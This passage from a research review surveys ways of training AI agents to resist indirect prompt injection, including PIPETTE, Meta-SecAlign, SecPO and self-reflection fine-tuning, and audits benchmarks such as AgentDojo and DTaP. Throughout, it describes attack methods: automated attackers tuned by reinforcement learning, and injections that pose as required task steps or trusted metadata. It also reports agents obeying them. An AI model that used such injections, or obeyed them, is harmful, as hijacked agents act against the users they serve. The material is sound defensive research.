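They ran both methods on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents that work in several steps, and saved every injection that succeeded. They then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each method's collection, by imitation or reinforcement learning. The test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo and three kinds of attack absent from training: a static attack with a single attempt, and two automated searches with up to about 250 attempts per pair. Each agent's score is the success rate of the attack that worked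 best against it.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. After reinforcement learning, however, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was less robust, with an attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. The last column of the table shows the results for PIPETTE, the researchers' own way of collecting attacks.

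| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Each of the 40 pairs is worth 2.5 points, so the 20-point gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith is eight pairs, and the other three gaps are one or two pairs each. In one of the four settings, PISmith's attacks produced the more robust agent. The experiment does not support the idea that training against a more successful attacker produces a more robust agent, but it is too small to establish the opposite.

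The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of attacks. When trained on the same attacks, every agent was less vulnerable after imitation than after reinforcement learning, but imitation usually reduced ordinary ability more. With PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B's benign utility fell from 61.86% to 53.61% after imitation and to 60.82% after reinforcement learning.

He and colleagues suspect that the two attackers kept reusing a few strategies. Reinforcement learning rewards any successful attack, so a model that finds one reliable trick can earn a high reward by repeating it in new words. Both existing methods encourage variety but measure it by differences in the text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings may therefore learn to resist only that trick.

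To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, and they condensed the descriptions into a list of strategies. Another model then graded from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. Against Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list leveled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stalled or declined after the early rounds, and PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. Nobody has compared the model's grades with human judgments, so the exact values deserve less trust than the ranking.

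PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the strategies already on the list do not explain well. PIPETTE rebuilds the list every 25 steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning the extra reward and the attacker has to look for another. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead pursue variety by training their attacker against many defending models at once, so that it doesn't specialize in one model's weaknesses.

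Agents trained on PIPETTE's collection had the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. But that collection was also the largest, with 8,299 successful injections against Qwen3-4B, compared with 7,132 for PISmith and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. Quantity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Going from RL-Hammer to PISmith added two-thirds more attacks without a consistent benefit, while going from PISmith to PIPETTE added only 16% more and attack success fell sharply. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the other two collections' weaker results, since the three methods also sample attacks differently. Training on equally large samples from each collection would be a better test.

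The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. During training, the agent gets feedback on individual words, which favors those the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. This gives the agent more information than a single score for the whole run, which can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up on the user's task.

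With both parts, attack success on AgentDojo, averaged over five static attacks with one attempt each, fell from 33.29% to 0.48% for Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% for Llama-3.1-8B. Benign utility rose slightly for both models. Under the stronger of the two searches, which allowed up to 248 attempts per pair, attack success also fell for two larger models, from 70.0% to 5.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

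These figures compare each trained agent with the original model, not with a copy trained on the same tasks without attacks. Training on the tasks alone probably can't explain the drop in static attack success, since clean training changed AgentDojo's attack success rate by only 1 or 2 points in ToolHazard. The 40 pairs in the search tests are also unrepresentative, because the researchers chose pairs on which a static attack had already worked against the original Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore show how agents do on hard cases, not across AgentDojo as a whole.

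The training and test benchmarks are also related. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. Some attacker goals are similar, although no task appears in both. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the average success rate across five static attacks also fell, from 21.35% to 0.55% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 22.30% to 1.75% for GPT-OSS-20B, so familiarity with AgentDojo's tools can't fully explain the improvement.

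### More environments or more kinds of environment

Experiments that vary the number of training environments have mostly measured ordinary skill. Song and colleagues found the largest improvement between 0 and 20 environments, with slower gains after that. *Agent-World* (2026) tested a wider range, from 0 to 1,978 environments. The average score across four kinds of task rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the gains shrank after about 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but the evidence is weak. The gain was larger from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

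Adding environments often adds training examples too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) separates them by keeping the total at 20,000 programming problems. Spreading the problems over four types of exercise instead of one improved the model's results on mathematics problems, which were outside the training domain. PIPETTE does not include this kind of comparison for attacks.

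Training data from many environments can still leave out an important condition. The full dataset that Song and colleagues used for imitation raised Qwen3-8B's overall score on an outside benchmark from 28.88% to 37.00%, but on the part of the benchmark where a necessary tool was missing, the score went from 33.5% to 33.0%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the training data, which covered 140 environments but had no examples of missing tools.

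Security tools can show similar gaps. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) examines a detector that looks for signs of an injection in a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word influences the others. The detector's developers had tuned it on examples written by GPT-4. On a dataset of simple one-turn prompts, it scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On AgentDojo, where injections are buried in tool output, it scored 0.57. A detector is different from a trained agent, but testing this one only on simple prompts would have missed its poor performance on injections in tool output.

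## Experiments that test trained agents on other benchmarks

Two related methods, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO, train a model to resist injections using ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, with an unrelated instruction planted in the accompanying text. The training data contains no tools, mailboxes or multi-step tasks. The researchers then gave the trained models tools and tested them on agent benchmarks that were not built for the training. Training and test differ much more than in ToolHazard, where one generator made both sets of environments, so a fall in attack success is better evidence that the model has learned something general.

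### Training without agent tasks

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, start from a public collection of general requests, many with accompanying data. In one example, the user asks for a recipe and the data is the word "omelette." They add an instruction from elsewhere in the collection to this data, in this case a question about the origins of yoga. The original model then writes a recipe from the input without the addition, and an answer about yoga from the added instruction alone. Training teaches the model to prefer the recipe when the input includes the added instruction.

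The older SecAlign method always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Trained this way, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's own request. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against this model, but its benign utility was only 15.5%. Putting the injected instruction at the start of the data in about half the examples raised benign utility to 84.5%, with an attack success rate of 1.9%.

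Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of responses. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability for the original model, which stays fixed. Write x_inj for the input with the planted instruction, x_clean for the input without it, y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the rejected one. Training minimizes −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

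m = β log [π(y₊ | x_inj) / π₀(y₊ | x_inj)] − β log [π(y₋ | x_inj) / π₀(y₋ | x_inj)].

The margin m grows as the model comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, and the constant β sets the scale. SecPO changes only the input to the original model:

m = β log [π(y₊ | x_inj) / π₀(y₊ | x_clean)] − β log [π(y₋ | x_inj) / π₀(y₋ | x_clean)].

Under certain assumptions, DPO is equivalent to rewarding good responses while penalizing the model for drifting from the original one. The penalty protects the model's general abilities. But the original model tends to obey instructions that an attacker injects into its input, as Chen, Peng and colleagues point out in *SecPO* (2026), so on those inputs the penalty keeps the trained model close to the behavior it should lose. A better reference for the penalty would respond to an injected input exactly as the original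 model responds to the clean one. No such model exists, but the developers planted the injected instruction themselves, so they can remove it and run the original model on the clean input.

On each example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the model in the same direction, with a strength proportional to σ(−m), where m is the loss's margin. Suppose the planted instruction moved the original model's log-odds by 40 toward the rejected response, and β is 0.1. When DPO's margin reaches 4, its σ(−m) is down to 0.02. SecPO's margin is then 4 − 0.1 × 40 = 0, so its σ(−m) is still 0.5. SecPO therefore keeps pushing the model on the injections that swayed the original model most, after DPO has nearly stopped. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

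The full SecPO recipe also trains against stronger attacks. During Llama-3.1-8B's training, an attacking model tried 240 versions of each planted instruction and kept the one that worked best against the current version of Llama. One of the resulting injections presents making an anagram of "fire" as a "strictly required" final validation step. The researchers reused these injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, so the attacks in Qwen's training were tuned against Llama.

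### Results on three benchmarks

Two of the three test benchmarks, AgentDojo and its extension AgentDyn, have already appeared in this report. The experiments use a later version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases. The third benchmark is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Some of its injections are in the data that tools return, and others are in tool descriptions or skill files. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to revise each attack against an agent such as one running GPT-5.1, and the researchers kept attacks that succeeded. The attacks are static, meaning they do not change when a new agent is tested, but each has already succeeded against a capable agent.

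Chen, Peng and colleagues published these attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B in October 2026. They left out 160 DTaP cases on macOS and Windows that they could not reproduce.

| Test | Cases | Attempts per case | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, static attack | 949 | 1 | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, static attack | 560 | 1 | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
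| DTaP, static attacks | 1,838 | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack | 80 | up to 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

A loss of ability doesn't explain the low rates. SecPO's benign utility on AgentDojo was 90.7%, and the original model's was 89.7%. Both completed 71.7% of the tasks on AgentDyn, but that benchmark has only 60 ordinary tasks, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed. Under attack on DTaP, SecPO completed 74.5% of the user's tasks and the original model completed 65.8%.

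Meta-SecAlign's protection appears to carry over very well to AgentDojo, fairly well to AgentDyn and hardly at all to DTaP. A developer who had tested it only on AgentDojo and AgentDyn would have greatly overestimated its protection on DTaP.

A possible reason, based on the table, is that Meta-SecAlign's protection carries over better to new tasks than to new attacks. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn tests have different tasks but use the same attack wording, AgentDojo's standard message that poses as the user. Most of the protection remained when the tasks changed. The adaptive test keeps AgentDojo's tasks but uses a search program to revise each injection against the model under test. The protection nearly disappeared in this test, with attacks succeeding in 63 of 80 cases, compared with 65 for the original model.

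An attacker with 800 attempts can also succeed through repeated tries, so the adaptive rates aren't directly comparable with the one-attempt rates. Meta-SecAlign did slow the attacker down, with successful attacks taking an average of 109 attempts, compared with 26 on the original model and 227 on SecPO. Even so, Meta-SecAlign seems to depend more on the form of the attack than on the agent's task.

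DTaP changes the tasks, the attacks and their locations together, so its result is harder to explain. One possible cause is that some injections are close in meaning to the user's task, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis when the user has asked for a diagnosis. But Meta-SecAlign helped little with or without this similarity. In the 481 cases that had it, attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 58.8% against the original model, and the published figures imply rates of about 43% and 48% in the remaining cases. Multiple injections in one task do not explain the result, because Meta-SecAlign did better than usual in the 123 cases that had them, at 33.3% against 51.2%.

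The strength of the attacks in training is a more likely explanation. Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a related method for models that reason before answering. Training with SecOPD's original, simple injections reduced attack success on DTaP only from 52.4% to 48.4%. Switching to the optimized injections, with no other change to the training data, reduced it to 15.5%. On AgentDojo, attack success was 3.0% with the simple injections and 0.0% with the optimized ones, so a developer who looked only at AgentDojo would have thought the choice mattered little.

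The researchers did not test SecPO's new loss separately from the stronger training attacks on DTaP, so how much the loss contributes there is unknown. They did test the two separately on SEP, a test of single requests with planted instructions. With 800 attempts per case, attacks succeeded 93.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% against a model trained with DPO on the stronger attacks, and 13.3% against one trained with SecPO on the same attacks. At least on SEP, both the stronger attacks and the new loss lowered the attack success rate.

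None of these experiments includes a copy of the model trained on the same requests without planted instructions, although in ToolHazard, training without planted instructions had little effect on AgentDojo results. On DTaP, comparing SecPO with Meta-SecAlign is more informative than comparing it with the original model, because SecPO and Meta-SecAlign start from the same collection of requests.

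The researchers examined all 140 attacks that succeeded against SecPO on DTaP and found that the injections often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a README file claimed that the project's tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an extra program using MD5, a hash function no longer considered secure. The agent did so and also finished the user's task, as it did in 75 of the 140 cases. Attackers who learned of this weakness could use such injections more often than DTaP does, which would make the 7.6% attack success rate an underestimate even for the same tasks.

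### The conditions of the tests

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both assume that the harness separates trusted text from untrusted text. The harness puts the user's request in one kind of message and outside data in another, and the model learns to ignore instructions in the second kind. This separation is a supporting factor in Cartwright's sense, and it was present in every test. In the published DTaP examples where an attacker had added a sentence to a tool's description, the test harness presented the added sentence as untrusted. A deployed harness might present the whole description as trusted.

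If labels were missing from 10% of otherwise typical DTaP runs, and training had no effect on those runs, SecPO's attack success rate would rise from 7.6% to 11.9%. It is not known whether SecPO has any effect when text is unlabeled, because the researchers put such cases outside the scope of their work.

The AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs also used a defense that repeats the user's request after the model reads outside data. All three versions of Qwen3.6-27B had this reminder, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them, but it could affect how large those differences are. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B with and without a similar reminder. Removing it raised attack success on AgentDojo from 14.1% to 22.6% for the original model, but only from 2.0% to 2.3% for the trained one. For Llama-3.3-70B, training therefore reduced attack success at least as much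 without the reminder as with it.

Qwen3.6-27B also had its reasoning switched off in both training and testing. The SecOPD result suggests that optimized injections help reasoning models too, but that result used a different training method.

Comparisons with other companies' models are much weaker evidence about training. Chen, Peng and colleagues report attack success rates on DTaP of 7.6% for SecPO in a harness called Qwen-Agent and 20.8% for GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, but the harness alone can produce such a gap. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on DTaP's full set of indirect attacks and found success rates of 46.7% in OpenAI's own agent software and 35.6% in OpenClaw. In the adaptive test on AgentDojo, there is no real difference between GPT-5.5's 11.3% and SecPO's 8.8%, which are nine and seven cases out of 80.

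### Training on agent runs with explanations

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, by contrast, trains on agent tasks. Its training set has 3,698 runs on five platforms, including a hotel booking service and an email sender, with injections in 38% of the tool outputs. The model learns to continue each task as an expert agent did when there was no attack. Before training, the model also proposes three possible next actions at each step, some of which follow the injection. A stronger model then explains what the user wanted, where the injection is, and what would go wrong if the agent took the bad action. The agent learns to write this kind of explanation before it acts.

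On AgentDojo, again with one attempt per case, the attack success rate fell from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% for Qwen3-8B. Benign utility rose from 27.84% to 37.11% for the Llama model but fell from 60.82% to 51.55% for the Qwen model.

The same experiments included Meta-SecAlign's version of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.95% on AgentDojo. The difference from 1.26% is only three cases out of 949, so AgentDojo can't separate the two methods. They differed much more under an adaptive attack. The researchers trained a separate RL-Hammer attacker against each model and tested it on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simpler, one-step attacks. After 20 rounds of attacker training, attacks succeeded 98.5% of the time against the original model, 69.5% against Meta-SecAlign and 17.5% against the model trained with explanations.

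Another experiment suggests that the realistic agent tasks in the training data do not explain this advantage alone. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same attacked runs and expert actions, but without the explanations. RL-Hammer, an attacker that can adapt, reached a final success rate of 60.0% against this model, almost the same as the 59.5% against the original model. The rate was 65.0% when the training included explanations that covered the user's goal and the injection but left out the comparison with bad actions, and 17.0% when it included the full explanations.

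The explanations also matter after training. When the researchers stopped the trained Qwen3-8B from reasoning before it acted, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%, close to the 16.97% for the original model with reasoning on. A developer who switched off reasoning to save time or money could therefore lose most of the protection. The Qwen models also received an instruction in the system prompt to look for injections, but that instruction by itself lowered attack success against the untrained Qwen3-8B only to 14.75%.

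### What three benchmarks can predict

To estimate how Meta-SecAlign would do on a fourth benchmark, a developer can start with the share of successful attacks that remain after training, which is the trained model's attack success rate divided by the original model's. In the static tests of Qwen3.6-27B, this ratio is 0.08 on AgentDojo, 0.22 on AgentDyn and 0.90 on DTaP. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −2.50, −1.52 and −0.10, with a mean of −1.38 and a standard deviation of 1.21.

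A simple forecast treats the four benchmarks as exchangeable, which means that nothing known in advance gives a reason to expect a higher ratio on one than on another. If the log ratios also follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the fourth is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = −1.38 ± 4.30 × 1.21 × √(4/3) = −1.38 ± 6.0.

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of benchmarks. The multiplier t is 4.30 because the spread is estimated from only three values; it would be 1.96 if the true spread were known. Converted back to ratios, the interval runs from about 0.0006 to 100. At the lower end, training stops all but one in 1,600 of the attacks that would have succeeded, while at the upper end it makes attacks 100 times as likely to succeed.

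The upper end is hard to believe, and impossible unless the original model's rate is 1% or less. A developer could reasonably assume that training never does harm, which caps the ratio at 1. Even then, the interval would range from almost complete protection to none. Stronger assumptions about how much benchmarks differ would narrow it further, but the forecast would then depend mostly on those assumptions.

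The 3,347 test cases measure the result on each benchmark quite precisely, but they do little to narrow the forecast for a new benchmark with different tasks and attacks. Meta-SecAlign's 45.9% on DTaP, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 43.6% to 48.2%, but that interval applies only to cases like those in DTaP. If we treat the cases as independent, chance within the benchmarks accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the log ratios. With unlimited cases in each of the three benchmarks, the prediction interval would still run from about 0.0007 to 96.

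Testing on more benchmarks would narrow the interval, but only to a point. Ten benchmarks with the same mean and spread would give an interval from 0.014 to 4.4. Even an unlimited number would give one from about 0.02 to 2.7, because the training really does work much better on some benchmarks than on others. To predict more precisely, a developer has to know what causes that variation.

Testing more models on one benchmark is no substitute for testing on other benchmarks. Meta-SecAlign's ratio on AgentDojo is between 0.08 and 0.24 for all five models with published results, from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B, so the training stopped at least three-quarters of the attacks there that would otherwise have succeeded. On DTaP, it stopped only a tenth of such attacks for Qwen3.6-27B, one of the five models.

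SecPO's three static ratios are 0, 0 and 0.15, and zero has no logarithm, but a cruder rule works without logarithms. If four benchmarks are exchangeable, each is equally likely to produce the worst result, so the chance that the fourth will be worse than the first three is at most one in four. Lowering that limit to one in 20 would take 19 earlier benchmarks instead of three.

### Why benchmarks are not a random sample

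These intervals, though already wide, assume that the three benchmarks are exchangeable, which is doubtful. AgentDyn is derived from AgentDojo, and the tests on both used the same attack and the same reminder. Their results may agree partly because of this overlap, so they provide less evidence than results from two unrelated benchmarks would. Treating the two as one benchmark and averaging their log ratios leaves two independent results. The same formula then gives an interval that spans 18 orders of magnitude, because two values provide almost no information about how much a third might differ.

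Researchers also choose benchmarks for convenience. They need one that is public, affordable to run and compatible with their model, and they often pick those that earlier papers used so that readers can compare results. These reasons are sensible, but they have nothing to do with whether a benchmark resembles deployment. The first ten sites in Allcott's electricity trials had a similar problem.

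A new benchmark may also be deliberately harder than the old ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues built DTaP partly because they considered AgentDojo's attacks unrealistic, and they selected attacks that had succeeded against a recent agent. If other designers do the same, forecasters who treat the next benchmark as typical of past ones will be too optimistic. But real attackers may be less inventive than benchmark designers, so the attacks in a given deployment could also be easier to resist.

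Counting each of DTaP's domains as a separate test wouldn't show how much results would vary with a different attacker, because all the domains share one automated attacker and one team's idea of what an attack looks like. Results for SecPO by domain would still help a developer whose agent only writes code, since attack success differs between domains. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code succeeded in none of the research cases and 56.0% of the coding cases.

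### What each set of benchmarks supports

A good result on one benchmark supports a claim only about that benchmark's tasks, attacks and harness. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 26.9% to 2.2%, which is far too large a drop to be chance. This shows that training on single requests can protect an agent that uses tools, which was not obvious in advance, but it gives no basis for expecting a twelvefold reduction elsewhere.

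AgentDojo and AgentDyn have different tasks, so together they are fair evidence that Meta-SecAlign's protection against one standard attack message does not depend on the details of the task. They don't test whether the protection depends on anything the two benchmarks share, including that message. A third benchmark with the same message would strengthen the evidence about tasks but would not show whether the protection extends to other attacks.

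Deliberately different benchmarks can support a broader claim, such as that training helps under every condition tested. Whether training helps at all is easiest to establish. Even on DTaP, Meta-SecAlign lowers the attack success rate from 50.8% to 45.9%, a drop unlikely to arise by chance (one-sided p ≈ 0.0015 if the cases are independent). But nearly half of the attacks still succeed, so a developer also needs to set a minimum effect size in advance. If training had to stop at least 80% of the attacks that succeed without it, SecPO's observed rates would meet the requirement in all four rows of the table and Meta-SecAlign's in only one.

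SecPO also resisted attacks placed in images, which its security training never included. Chen, Peng and colleagues wrote instructions onto images and revised them up to 1,600 times per case, with three different attacker goals. None of the attacks succeeded against SecPO, while between 77% and 100% succeeded against Meta-SecAlign. Together with the results from DTaP and the adaptive test, these results support the claim that SecPO gives Qwen3.6-27B substantial protection across different tasks, locations and attacks, as long as the harness labels untrusted text correctly. They don't show how often attacks would succeed in any particular deployment.

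These tests are most useful when researchers change one thing at a time. They could put DTaP's attacks into AgentDojo's tasks and AgentDojo's standard attack message into DTaP's tasks, then test a trained and an untrained copy of a model on all four combinations of attacks and tasks. If Meta-SecAlign failed on DTaP's attacks in both sets of tasks, developers would know to look at the attacks in their own logs. If it failed on DTaP's tasks under both kinds of attack, they would need to look at their workflows instead. Repeating the tests without the labels would show how much of SecPO's protection depends on them.

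## Audits of the benchmarks and of what trained models learned

Meta-SecAlign's protection looked strong on AgentDojo and weak on DTaP. Differences in the tasks and attacks probably explain much of that gap, but faults in a benchmark can also make its results misleading. For example, its attacks may be too easy to spot, or its software may miscount. Several recent audits check benchmarks for such faults, and others examine what the trained models learned to react to.

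### Whether one safety score can replace another

A developer choosing a model for an agent may compare candidates on a single safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested that practice in *Safety, or Just Capability?* by running up to 22 models released in 2024 or 2025 on four benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful task its own user requests. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell unsafe runs from harmless ones by reading other agents' logs.

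A model can do fairly well on R-Judge's main score without reading the logs at all. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe runs that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Unsafe runs make up 52.7% of the logs, so a model that labels every run "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five had some ability to distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

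The answer to the title's question depends on which measure is used. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe runs had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless runs that a model recognized as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst InjecAgent score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well by failing. But AgentHarm scores also correlated with resistance to jailbreaks (0.72 after controlling for general knowledge), so they can't reflect incompetence alone.

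For security training, the most useful comparison would be between AgentDojo and InjecAgent, since both test injections, but only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to say whether the two benchmarks agree. Wang and colleagues had already seen a small group of models give a misleading result. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

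*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that four benchmarks gave contradictory rankings of 12 newer models. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. Agreement among the rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10, no better than chance.

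That result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent, so InjecAgent could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo figures are also hard to believe. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent but 100% on AgentDojo, over 250 cases with one attempt each. Chen, Peng and colleagues measured only 11.3% for GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo cases, even with up to 800 attempts.

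Li and colleagues consider the 100% rates genuine and point out that AgentDojo's four main domains rank the models similarly. But the domains would also agree if the software had counted every resisted attack as successful. This explanation is a guess from the published figures and would need to be checked against the code. If it is right, the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, the strongest disagreement in the study, changes from −0.53 to 0.53.

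Even a sound finding of contradictory rankings would be weak evidence about whether training carries over, because neither study compares trained and untrained copies of a model. Suppose training halves attack success everywhere. Model A might go from 40% to 20% on one benchmark and from 30% to 15% on another, while model B goes from 30% to 15% on the first and from 40% to 20% on the second. The benchmarks would rank the models in opposite orders even though training halved attack success on both.

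### A filter that nearly empties the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a second language model between an agent and its tools. This filter reads the user's request and each tool output, then rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. It is an ordinary model with a fixed prompt and no security training of its own. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o against standard attacks that did not adapt to the filter (on AgentDojo, one attempt per case):

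| Benchmark | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Benign utility, no filter | Benign utility, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0.00% | 83.02% | 74.09% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% | 72.83% | 64.25% |
| InjecAgent, basic attack | 8.30% | 0.30% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench, with attacks added | 56.09% | 0.00% | 51.73% | 59.09% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench is 16.33%. They attribute these successes to the scoring. Some of the attacker's tools do nothing visibly harmful, so the filter doesn't block them, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack.

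If a general-purpose model can find nearly every injection with one prompt, the injections must be conspicuous. A trained agent could reach a 0% attack success rate by learning to spot the same features, and the benchmark score wouldn't distinguish it from an agent whose defense doesn't depend on them. The researchers also wrote seven new templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes beside an obvious decoy. In AgentDojo's Slack domain, where the standard attack never got past the filter, these templates succeeded in 12.5% of cases.

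The audit also found faults in how the benchmarks were built. Some AgentDojo injections replace text that the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker. Some checks are too strict. One fails the agent if a colleague's inbox contains two new messages instead of one, even when one of them is correct. Repairing these faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. In the unrepaired version, an agent that learned to resist attacks would get no credit for it on tasks that the injections made impossible.

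Agent Security Bench has a fault in the other direction, which inflates attack success. At each step, it adds the attacker's tools to the agent's shortlist even if the agent didn't choose them. In a repaired version, where the agent could choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. A defense can therefore lower attack success by at most about 9 points in that version. PIPETTE's second test was on this benchmark, so the size of its improvement there depends partly on which version He and colleagues used.

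### What AgentDyn corrects

Some defenses do well on AgentDojo because its tasks are simple. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool's output. A defense can therefore fix the plan in advance and refuse every deviation with little loss in task completion. AgentDojo's data also rarely contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so ignoring all instructions in tool outputs rarely makes the agent fail a task.

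Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDyn also restricts where an attacker can write. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a personal website, which would require the owner's cooperation or a break-in. In AgentDyn's version of that website, it can appear only in an advertising banner.

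Several defenses that had looked strong became unusable. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, had an attack success rate of 0% but completed none of the tasks. The ProtectAI filter, which discards any tool output it flags as suspicious, cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 53.33% to 0%. Neither defense trains the agent in security, but a model trained to ignore every instruction in the data it reads would fail in the same way.

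Meta-SecAlign's 70B model did much better, with a benign utility of 55.00%. Its attack success rate was 8.98%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. The original Llama-3.3-70B had a slightly higher attack success rate of 11.91%, but it completed only 10.00% of the ordinary tasks in this setup. An agent that can't complete an ordinary purchase probably can't complete a fraudulent one either, so comparing the two attack rates doesn't show how much the training helped.

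AgentDyn improves the tasks far more than the attacks. It uses AgentDojo's standard attack message and acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models. It also instructs every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. In a real deployment, those requests might have prevented some attacks.

### Faulty checks and unreliable judges

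Even with good tasks and attacks, a benchmark needs a way to determine what happened in each run. τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, compares the final state of a database with the state that a reference solution would produce. The software produces the reference state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in it, and it does not restore the agent's version afterward.

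τ-bench's own score is unaffected, because the software records the agent's result before the reset. But some test harnesses score the run again after it ends. They then compare the reference solution with itself, and nearly everything passes. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this error in his own harness and corrected it by replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database. Over 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, enough to change which one came first.

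Those runs contained no attacks, but a check for successful attacks could fail in the same way. If it looked for a fraudulent payment after such a reset, the payment would be gone and the attack would count as a failure. If a developer used this check on both the trained and untrained copies of an agent, both attack success rates would be near zero, which would hide any benefit of training. Useless training would seem highly effective if the developer used the check only on the trained copy, perhaps because they had changed harnesses between the two tests.

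The remedy is to test the scoring software. Chen planted 21 faults in each of three test targets, and a set of eight simple checks caught 56 of the 63. Some of these checks feed the scoring software a run whose correct result is already known. A developer could do the same with a few runs in which the attack is known to have succeeded and a few in which it failed.

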